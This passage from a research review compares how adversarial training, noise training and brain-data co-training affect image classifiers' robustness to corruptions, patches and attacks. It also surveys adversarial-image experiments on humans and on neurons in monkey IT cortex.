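Adversarial training left the average unchanged because gains on some degradations offset losses on others. It raised the scores for noise from 0.81 to 0.95 and for blur from 0.78 to 0.94, but lowered those for contrast from 0.87 to 0.75, for brightness from 0.94 to 0.87 and for translation from 0.89 to 0.81. With a different mix of degradations, the same network would have looked more robust or less robust on average. The word "independent" therefore describes this average better than it describes the individual degradations.

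Ford and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. They compared an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one trained on Gaussian noise of varying strength, up to 0.1. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five severity levels. Shot noise imitates the grain in photos taken in dim light.

| Degradation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise |
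|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 82.1 | 74.2 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5 | 83.5 | 80.0 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Low contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| All degradations tested | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on images with noise and some kinds of blur, but reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. The losses were largest at the highest severity, where adversarial training lowered accuracy from 86 to 55 percent for low contrast and from 77 to 44 percent for fog.

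Training on noise also made the networks somewhat harder to attack with 100-step PGD, though less so than adversarial training did. The linear example suggests how this can be consistent with the result of Laugros and colleagues, whose network trained on ten degradations became no harder to attack. Suppose the error rate under noise of 0.1 drops from 19 to 4 percent. The classifier's boundary for the 224-pixel photograph would then be twice as far away, but a change of about 0.12 levels per value would still cross it. The smallest perturbations that Laugros and colleagues used were more than ten times that size. A test could detect such a gain only if its perturbations were very small, because larger ones would fool both networks.

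Even gains in accuracy on noisy images can be specific to how experimenters apply the noise. When Ford and colleagues added severe noise directly to test images, an ImageNet network trained on noise classified 57 percent of them correctly. It classified only 10 percent correctly on the published versions of the same images, which had also been JPEG-compressed, although people can hardly see the difference between the two sets.

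### What adversarial training changes in a network

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* offers a partial explanation for the pattern of gains and losses. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) gradually removed fine detail from images and measured how much each network needed to classify them correctly. Adversarially trained networks needed less detail than ordinary ones, so they seem to depend more on coarse shapes.

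A network that ignores fine detail should tolerate noise, which mostly adds fine detail, and blur, which removes it. It should tolerate fog less well, because fog adds broad, smooth patches at the scale on which the network now depends. Low contrast could also cause trouble, because adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small differences in brightness, and only those differences distinguish the object from its background in a low-contrast image. This explanation fits the results, but Liu and colleagues' filtering test doesn't show that these mechanisms cause them.

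Adversarial training usually made networks worse overall at recognizing degraded photographs. Liu and colleagues scored networks on ImageNet-C as 100 minus their error relative to AlexNet's, so higher is better. Adversarial training lowered the score of a 50-layer residual network from 23.3 to 15.3 and that of ConvNeXt-L, a large, modern convolutional network, from 55.4 to 40.7. It raised the score of one midsized vision transformer from 34.3 to 36.6. Some of the losses came from lower accuracy on clean images, which fell from 75.9 to 66.1 percent for the residual network.

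These results differ from the overall gain on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network was especially poor at handling noise and had more room to improve. So whether the effect is positive or negative depends on the images, the network and the mix of degradations. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with vision components from very large-scale adversarial training handled every tested corruption better than earlier robust models did. Because that comparison is between robust models, it doesn't show that adversarial training beats ordinary training on degraded images.

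### Comparisons across many networks

Researchers can compare different networks, rather than change one network's training, to see whether those that do well on degraded images also tend to do well under attack. RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, ranks models separately on common corruptions and size-limited attacks, so a model's place in one list doesn't show where it would place in the other.

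In the largest comparison, *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 ImageNet models. They measured accuracy on ImageNet-C and accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks, both relative to accuracy on clean images. The two measures were not significantly correlated across all the models ($p=0.84$).

The relationship between accuracy on corrupted images and accuracy under attack depended on which models were compared. Convolutional networks that did better on corrupted images tended to do worse under attack, while the reverse was true of transformers. The negative relationship held for convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet set but not for those trained on a larger version. When Hesse and colleagues used a smaller collection of models, similar to one in earlier work, they found a correlation of 0.65 between the two accuracies. A researcher with only a few dozen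 models could therefore have confidently concluded that models better at one task are generally better at the other.

One training recipe uses 600 passes through the data and newer techniques, but no adversarial examples. Among 19 models, relative accuracy under attack rose from 0.12 with standard training to 0.47 with this recipe, while relative accuracy on corruptions fell from 0.50 to 0.06. FGSM and PGD probably overstated the gain under attack, because accuracy under AutoAttack dropped below 10 percent for nearly all models without adversarial training.

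This collapse also limits what we can learn from the correlations, because if almost every ordinary model fails under a strong attack, corruption accuracy has little variation left to predict. Hesse and colleagues repeated their analysis with AutoAttack and report that all the statistically significant conclusions stayed the same, but the average score fell from 0.20 to 0.04.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) narrowed one layer of a vision transformer in steps, which lowered its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 77.2 to 50.2 percent. Here too, robustness to attack was low throughout, even with the widest layer. A network can therefore gain 27 percentage points of accuracy on degraded images and remain about as easy to attack.

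Models for medical images can also do well on degraded images and poorly under attack. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), a small vision transformer kept 92 percent of its clean performance under common corruptions but only 18 percent under PGD. Another model kept 96 and 30 percent. Because that model was less accurate on most of the clean datasets, it had less accuracy to lose, so its higher percentages are weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness are linked.

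### Noise as a check on claimed defenses

Ford and colleagues propose using this link to check claimed defenses, and being suspicious of any that don't improve accuracy under noise at all. They tested several published defenses that had seemed robust only because of gradient masking, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Noise tests don't need gradients, so they could have revealed this problem early.

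Passing the check proves little about whether a network resists attack, as the LCANets show. A network can also fail the check and still resist small perturbations. One network adversarially trained on MNIST digits did this, withstanding small perturbations but doing worse under noise than an ordinary network. When noise turned random pixels black, it was 27.5 percent accurate, compared with 81.4 percent for the ordinary one. It had apparently learned to first turn every pixel fully black or fully white, which erases small changes to the pixels but not the large ones that noise can make. Its response to the image is far from linear, so the formula linking noise and distance doesn't apply.

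Competition between units can also involve abrupt thresholds. In networks where it does, accuracy on noisy images may be an especially poor predictor of how small a change to an image can cause an error.

### Random occluders, worst occluders and patches

Evidence about noise doesn't necessarily apply to occlusion. Noise and small-budget attacks both change every pixel a little, whereas an occluder completely replaces a few regions and leaves the rest untouched. The occluder removes information, so the network has to rely on what remains. A small-budget attack removes almost no information that a person would use but adds a weak misleading signal everywhere, so filling in missing parts doesn't help against it.

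The large comparisons provide little evidence about occlusion, because ImageNet-C doesn't include it. Laugros and colleagues tested occlusion with squares of 5 to 15 percent of the image size. Training on occlusion and nine other degradations gave no protection against attack. Adversarial training left the occlusion score almost unchanged (0.94, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary network). These occluders were mild, and a score of 0.95 leaves little room for improvement, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with heavy occlusion.

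Occlusion also has a worst case. A gray square of 50 by 50 pixels, which covers 5 percent of the 224-pixel photograph, can go in $175^2=30{,}625$ places. If the network errs for 1 percent of these, its average accuracy on the photograph is 99 percent, but an opponent who chooses the position can always cause an error. Researchers can compute this worst case exactly by trying every position, which is impossible for small changes spread over the whole image.

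If an opponent also chooses what the square contains, it becomes an adversarial patch, which is far more powerful. Printed patches and stickers are among the most common physical attacks on vision systems, according to Gupta and Passerone (2025). *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* distinguishes patches with natural corruptions from patches designed to mislead a network.

The linear classifier shows how much the patch's design matters. Assume again that the weights have equal size and the boundary is 0.23 away, and that the part of the photograph under the square is medium gray. If each of the 7,500 values in the square becomes 0 or 1 at random, the changes mostly cancel. They move the image toward or away from the boundary by about 0.11, which causes an error around 2 percent of the time. If an attacker picks each value to lower the margin, the changes move the image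 by 9.7 in the direction of the boundary, more than 40 times the distance needed. A designed patch of 8 by 8 pixels would be enough to cause an error.

The example shows why accuracy with random occluders is weak evidence about accuracy with adversarial patches, even when both cover the same area. Real networks are not linear, and one that pools evidence from many regions might limit the influence of any one patch. But the experiments with random debris and bubbles do not show how well the recurrent networks would do against an occluder in the worst position, let alone a designed patch.

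Recurrence could even make adversarial patches more effective, because lateral connections that spread activity from the visible parts of an object into a gap could also spread it from a patch into its surroundings. Connections that learned to discount occluders might instead suppress the patch. Testing with random debris would not show which of these happens, because debris rarely resembles a coherent part of another object.

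### Pattern completion and crafted inputs

The attractor model of Tang and colleagues suggests a more direct argument for attack resistance. If its lateral connections can correct the wrong signs caused by missing parts, they might also correct those caused by an adversarial perturbation.

Whether lateral connections correct a perturbation depends on the state it leaves the network in before settling begins. Suppose an idealized network has 4,096 units, each with a value of $+1$ or $-1$, and always settles on the nearest stored pattern. It stores one pattern for a dog and an unrelated one for a cat, and the two differ in about half of the units, or 2,048.

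Suppose missing parts of the dog flip 40 percent of the units at random, so that the state differs from the dog pattern in 1,638 units. Half of the flips move the state toward the cat and half move it away, which leaves it about 2,048 units from the cat. The network therefore settles on the dog. It could tolerate random errors in almost 50 percent of its units.

An attacker would flip only units in which the two patterns differ. After 1,025 such flips, a quarter of all the units, the state differs from the dog in 1,025 units and from the cat in 1,023. The network then settles on the cat, although fewer units have the wrong sign than in the example with missing parts. It flips the 1,023 units that still differ from the cat, so pattern completion works as well as before but produces a perfect copy of the wrong pattern.

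An attacker can change units only by changing pixels, so the difficulty of an attack depends on how many pixels it takes to flip the right units. In Tang and colleagues' model, that number depends on AlexNet, which sets the starting state. Attacks on a feedforward network succeed by changing activity in its upper layers, and the recurrent connections at the top do nothing to prevent this. Attractors could still help when a perturbation only just causes an error in the original classifier. The state may still be nearer to the correct object, in which case settling would restore the right answer. But an attacker with full knowledge of the network would aim for a state from which it settles on the wrong object.

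Attractors in the top layer therefore move the decision boundary, but not necessarily farther from the image. For example, settling did not protect the ordinarily trained deep equilibrium models.

Settling might do more good in an early layer, before later layers can amplify the perturbation. An extreme case is a network that stores whole photographs and compares pixels directly. Suppose two stored photographs, a dog and a cat, are 100 units apart. An attacker who starts from the dog photograph has to move it 50 units to make it nearer to the cat. Even if the difference between the photographs is spread evenly over all the pixel values, each value must change by about 33 brightness levels, well over the usual budget of 8.

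A useful classifier has to recognize new photographs, however, and these are far from all the stored ones. Suppose a new dog photograph is 90 units from the stored dog and 91 from the stored cat. It then lies only

$$\frac{91^2-90^2}{2\times100}\approx0.9$$

units from the boundary between them, and a change of about 0.6 levels per value is enough to cross it. The same attractors that give strong protection to a familiar image give almost none to an unfamiliar one.

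To resist attacks on new images, a network would need features that place different dogs close together and far from cats, and that barely change when the pixels change slightly. Recurrent connections could help compute such features, but completing occluded objects doesn't require this stability to small pixel changes. Researchers could measure the stability in an attractor model by finding the smallest perturbation that causes an error, both before any recurrent steps and after the state has settled, with a new attack for each case. They could also check whether the starting state is closer to the correct object or to the wrong one, both for adversarial images and for fragments that flip the same number of units.

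## Adversarial tests of humans and monkeys

The argument that primate vision can guide the design of robust networks assumes that people and monkeys resist small adversarial perturbations, and that late, recurrent processing is the reason. Experiments have shown that people and monkeys do resist these perturbations, though not completely, but have hardly tested whether recurrence is the reason.

### Brief, masked pictures

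In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed on networks could mislead people who saw the images only briefly. They reasoned that a short exposure limits recurrent processing, which should make the brain behave more like a feedforward network.

The researchers computed each perturbation on ten convolutional networks at once, since a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool a new one. A simulated retina in front of each network blurred the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. The perturbation limit was 32/255, four times the usual 8/255. People could notice the change, but the researchers judged that it left the picture's content intact.

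Thirty-eight people chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast noise masks. Some pictures were unaltered, and others had a perturbation toward the wrong category. A third set of pictures had the same kind of perturbation turned upside down, which lowers image quality about as much but hardly affects networks.

People made more errors with the adversarial perturbations than with the upside-down ones. Elsayed and colleagues show the size of this effect only in graphs, but *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval) in what appears to be the same experiment. By comparison, the attacks succeeded 57 to 89 percent of the time on two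 networks that were not used to compute them.

In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an airplane with a perturbation toward "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". They chose the targeted category more often than chance, so the perturbations carried some information about that category and didn't only make the pictures harder to see.

### Does more time restore accuracy?

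Elsayed and colleagues say their images fool people with limited viewing time but not people with unlimited time, and suggest that lateral and top-down connections may explain the difference. But their evidence about unlimited viewing comes from their own inspection of the images and an email survey in which 13 people judged one picture of a spider, not from a controlled experiment.

Veerabadran and colleagues ran a version of the cat and dog task without a time limit. People still made more errors on adversarial images (13.5 percent) than on control images (8.9 percent). This gap of 4.6 points is within the range found with brief presentation, although that range covers all three pairs of categories and different participants. The researchers suggest that such large perturbations may simply hide parts of the picture that people need. If so, this could also explain some errors in the brief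 version.

Even if the gap did close with time, this wouldn't show that recurrence had corrected the perturbation. Suppose an observer has a sensitivity $d'$ of 1 for a briefly shown picture, and a perturbation lowers it by 20 percent. In a two-way choice, accuracy falls from 76.0 to 71.4 percent. If a longer look raises $d'$ to 4 and the perturbation still lowers it by 20 percent, accuracy falls only from 99.8 to 98.8 percent. The gap shrinks from almost five points to one because the task has become easy.

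Elsayed and colleagues also point out that people with unlimited time might be equally vulnerable to perturbations designed for them. Perturbations computed on feedforward networks may fail to transfer to a brain that has had time to use its recurrent connections, just as they often fail to transfer between dissimilar networks.

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues found little transfer from networks to people when people had more time, 1.5 seconds per picture. They computed perturbations on 14 networks to make human faces look like monkey faces and the reverse. Even at a typical change of 28 brightness levels per pixel, the perturbations had essentially no effect on people or on face-selective neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw each picture for only 100 milliseconds, so long viewing can't fully explain the lack of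 transfer.

### Small biases with unlimited viewing

People can be sensitive to a perturbation without misclassifying the picture. To measure this sensitivity, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. One version of an omelet might have a perturbation toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". People had to say which omelet looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck.

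In three such experiments, each with almost 400 people, participants chose the same version as the networks about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The perturbation budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255, and the effect was reliable even at the smallest. At that budget, in the experiment with two competing categories, people's choices matched the perturbation 52 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for a network that was not used to compute it.

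Despite these figures, people made relatively few errors when they classified single images, even at 16/255. The experiments therefore show that small perturbations can influence people, but they don't rule out that such perturbations rarely change what people report. They also show that late processing doesn't erase the adversarial signal, since people had ample time for it.

The agreement between people and networks also depends on the task. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often anticipate which label a machine would give to an adversarial image, which is different from being fooled by the image themselves. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) dispute the importance of that finding in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found that agreement dropped to near chance when they controlled for the choice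 of images and answers, and suggest that people had been making educated guesses from superficial features such as color.

### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

The effects on people are much larger when the perturbations come from adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) asked 119 people online to sort pictures into nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds without a mask.

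The researchers limited the $L_2$ norm of each perturbation, with brightness values between 0 and 1. At a limit of 30, perturbations from an adversarially trained 50-layer residual network changed about 90 percent of people's answers. When the perturbations targeted a specific wrong category, people chose it about 60 percent of the time, while chance was 11 percent. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

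A budget of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 brightness levels per value in a 224-pixel photograph. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, calculate that the 32/255 budget of Elsayed and colleagues corresponds to 48.7 on the same scale. So a smaller perturbation had a far larger effect, even without a mask. The tasks differed, but Gaziv and colleagues' own comparison between ordinary and robust networks also supports the conclusion that people may appear robust in an experiment only because the perturbations were computed with the wrong network.

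These answers may not be mistakes. Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks tend to contain visible features of the target category. If a perturbation adds a cat's face to a picture of a dog, a person who answers "cat" may be describing the new picture correctly. The definition of worst-case robustness assumes that the correct label stays the same, which becomes doubtful as the budget grows. Guo and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues showing that an attacker with a budget above about 20 can fool people by pasting in another object.

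Some evidence suggests that more than pasting is involved. Random perturbations of size 30 don't disrupt recognition, and blending in a photograph from the target category, within the same budget, didn't make people choose that category. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, so the perturbed pictures also remain much closer to their originals than to other photographs. Still, 30 is about two and a half times the $L_2$ size of a perturbation that changes every value by 8 levels, so the result doesn't show that people fail at the budgets usual for networks.

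Gaziv and colleagues also varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds and found that it made little difference. This is evidence that looking longer is not enough to undo the effect of a perturbation. It is weaker evidence about recurrence, because without a mask, recurrent processing can continue after a briefly shown picture disappears. A test of recurrence would have to compare responses to the same images with and without a mask afterward.

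### Attacks on neurons in monkey IT

Guo and colleagues measured how strongly adversarial perturbations affect individual recording sites in IT cortex. For each site $i$, they defined its sensitivity at a budget $\varepsilon$ as

$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\right].$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the site's response to image $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to many ordinary images. A sensitivity of 1 means the worst perturbation changes the response by one standard deviation. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ makes it possible to compare neurons with units in artificial networks.

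Finding the maximum requires a gradient, which the brain doesn't provide. The researchers therefore built a substitute:

1. They took an adversarially trained network and added an output for each of 21 IT sites in a monkey.
2. They used PGD on this model to find the perturbations that should most change each site's response.
3. They showed the original and perturbed images to the monkey for 100 milliseconds each and recorded the responses.
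4. They retrained the model on those responses and repeated the process the next day, for six days in total.

The attack improved as the model improved. At a perturbation budget of 1, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. A perturbation of this size changes a typical pixel value by less than one brightness level, and people who tried to detect it were right 51 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

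The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary 50-layer residual network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The comparison favored the monkey, because the researchers attacked the artificial units using the networks' exact gradients but attacked the neurons using only an imperfect model. Apart from measurement error, the true sensitivity of the IT sites is therefore at least as high as the measured value.

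Small perturbations could also reverse a site's preferences. At a budget of about 2.5, perturbed pictures from a site's least preferred category drove it as strongly as pictures from its most preferred one. At a budget of 10, they drove it to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for its most preferred category.

### From fragile neurons to perception

A monkey's perception can be more stable than the responses of its individual neurons. In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog argue that the recordings are weak evidence about the robustness of perception, because IT represents an object through the joint activity of many neurons. If a decision depends on the average of 100 sites, a perturbation that moves one site by three standard deviations and leaves the others alone moves the average by only 0.03 of one site's standard deviation. Lonnqvist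 and colleagues assume that the perturbations didn't fool the monkey, but the experiment didn't measure its choices.

Guo and colleagues suggest that primate recognition may be less robust than people think, or that some unknown mechanism may correct errors across the IT population or in a later area. Recurrence could provide such a mechanism, but so could a feedforward readout that averages over many neurons.

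Later work shows that an attacker can shift the activity of several sites together. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, chose a target pattern of activity across about ten IT sites and used a fitted model to find perturbations that would produce it. In three monkeys, these nearly imperceptible perturbations typically shifted the activity by 2.7 standard deviations in the chosen direction, about two and a half times as much as in unintended directions.

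This weakens the argument that only isolated neurons are fragile, but ten sites are a tiny sample of the roughly 10 million neurons in IT. The researchers also didn't measure perception. They suggest that many different IT states may correspond to the same percept, in which case a perturbation could change IT activity greatly without changing what the monkey sees.

### The limits on attacking a brain

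Because nobody can compute gradients through a brain, every experiment on people described here used perturbations computed on artificial networks, and the attacks on IT relied on a model fitted to a few neurons. Human accuracy in these tests is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case robustness. The same is true of accuracy for Greco and colleagues' recurrent networks, which were tested only on transferred perturbations.

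Making an adversarial image for a person using only their answers would take too many trials. Estimating a gradient by changing one color value at a time would require showing more than 150,000 versions of one 224 × 224-pixel photograph, even if the person always answered consistently. Participants in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment each completed between 140 and 950 trials. Other black-box attacks need fewer trials, but human answers are noisy, and people get tired and remember pictures.

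In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two adversarially trained classifiers disagree. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' categories. Each of four classifiers agreed with people at chance (49 to 51 percent of the time) on images designed to target that classifier, but 65 to 72 percent of the time on images designed for other classifiers. People's choices matched the majority answer of the other participants about 86 percent of the time.

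None of the images in this experiment were designed to fool the human participants. People might look less consistent if someone could design images for one person's visual system, just as the classifiers looked much worse on images designed for them. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people have such individual weaknesses. Their images also came from an image generator rather than from small changes to photographs, so the percentages don't measure worst-case robustness.

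A better model of the brain would allow a stronger attack, but adversarially trained networks do not necessarily resemble the brain in every respect. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared decisions decoded from networks with decisions decoded from monkey V4 and IT. Nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to the monkeys than ordinary networks were. Such networks can evidently be used to find images that affect people without matching the brain's representation as a whole. No one has yet measured human worst-case robustness, and there may be perturbations more harmful than any found so far.

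### Late responses to adversarial images

Neural recordings could test the role of recurrence more directly. If late processing corrects adversarial perturbations, their disruption of object information in IT should shrink after about 150 milliseconds. If recurrence instead reinforces misleading features as it would real ones, the disruption should persist or grow.

No one appears to have published recordings that test this. Guo and colleagues, and Gaziv and colleagues in 2025, counted all the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds as one response. That window includes both the first wave of activity and the time at which IT solves many challenge images. Dividing the same recordings into 10-millisecond windows would show how the effect of a perturbation develops, although 170 milliseconds is too early to capture most of the late response.

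*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used a design that researchers could adapt to test adversarial images. The experiment recorded electrical brain activity (EEG) from 31 people and fMRI from 27 while they viewed 24 natural images. A mask appeared either 17 or 600 milliseconds after the target. The late mask left recurrent processing undisturbed for over half a second, while the stimulation was otherwise the same. Adding adversarial images and images with flipped perturbations would show whether the early mask impairs recognition of the adversarial images more. Researchers would have to make the two sets equally difficult, because a mask can impair recognition more when the signal is weak, whatever the type of image.

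Such an experiment would not show which kind of recurrence matters. Silencing prefrontal cortex, as Kar and DiCarlo did for ordinary images, could test whether one top-down loop contributes to resistance, but nobody has a comparable way to silence lateral connections in IT.

### Training networks on brain data

Some researchers try to transfer the brain's robustness to networks without knowing where it comes from. They train a network to classify images and also to represent them as the brain does. The loss then has two parts:

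$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{brain}}.$$

The first part penalizes wrong labels, the second penalizes differences from brain recordings, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

Dapello and colleagues, who also developed the V1 front end, applied this approach to monkey IT in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (2023). Their penalty compares which images the network and IT each represent as similar. Training with it improved robustness to white-box attacks and made the network's errors more like people's. The penalty trains the network to match the result of IT's processing rather than its circuits, so the improvement doesn't show that recurrence is necessary. If anything, a feedforward network that becomes more robust this way is evidence that such gains don't require recurrence.

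EEG is much easier to collect than recordings from inside a monkey's brain. In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) trained 24 variants of a 50-layer residual network to both classify more than 16,000 photographs and predict the EEG signals of ten people who had viewed them. They then attacked the networks with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

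Training on EEG made the networks modestly more robust. Networks that predicted the EEG better also tended to gain more robustness, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61 depending on the attack. This link was strongest for signals between 90 and 140 milliseconds after the picture appeared, before the period usually called the late response. Fast recurrent loops can already contribute by then, but the result doesn't particularly support the idea that late processing provides the robustness. Pictures are also easiest to tell apart from the EEG at around 100 milliseconds, so the timing of the link may partly reflect when the signal is clearest.

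Networks trained on shuffled EEG or random numbers also became somewhat more robust, though less so than those trained on real EEG. Part of the gain must therefore come from the extra training task or the signal's general statistics, rather than from information about how people see particular pictures.

In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024), Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid found that pixel similarities could replace the neural data in a method by Li and colleagues, which trains a network to match the similarities between images as represented in mouse V1. The V1 similarities came from a model fitted to recordings, and they correlated at 0.83 with similarities computed from the pixels.

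Attias and colleagues replaced the V1 similarities with a simple rule. If two images had a pixel similarity above a threshold, typically 0.8, the network had to represent them as nearly identical. If the similarity was between $-0.8$ and $0.8$, it had to represent them as unrelated. Networks trained with this rule withstood Gaussian noise, transferred FGSM perturbations and a black-box attack called the Boundary Attack about as well as networks trained with the V1 data. Using the raw pixel similarities without a threshold helped less, and didn't help against FGSM.

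Neither the pixel rule nor the V1 data protected against SimBA, another black-box attack, and the tests of the pixel rule included no white-box attack. The pixel rule mainly made networks less sensitive to fine detail, which helps against some perturbations but not all. The result may not extend to IT, whose representation is much further from the pixels. But it shows that a robustness gain from brain data need not depend on anything specific to the brain, or on recurrence.
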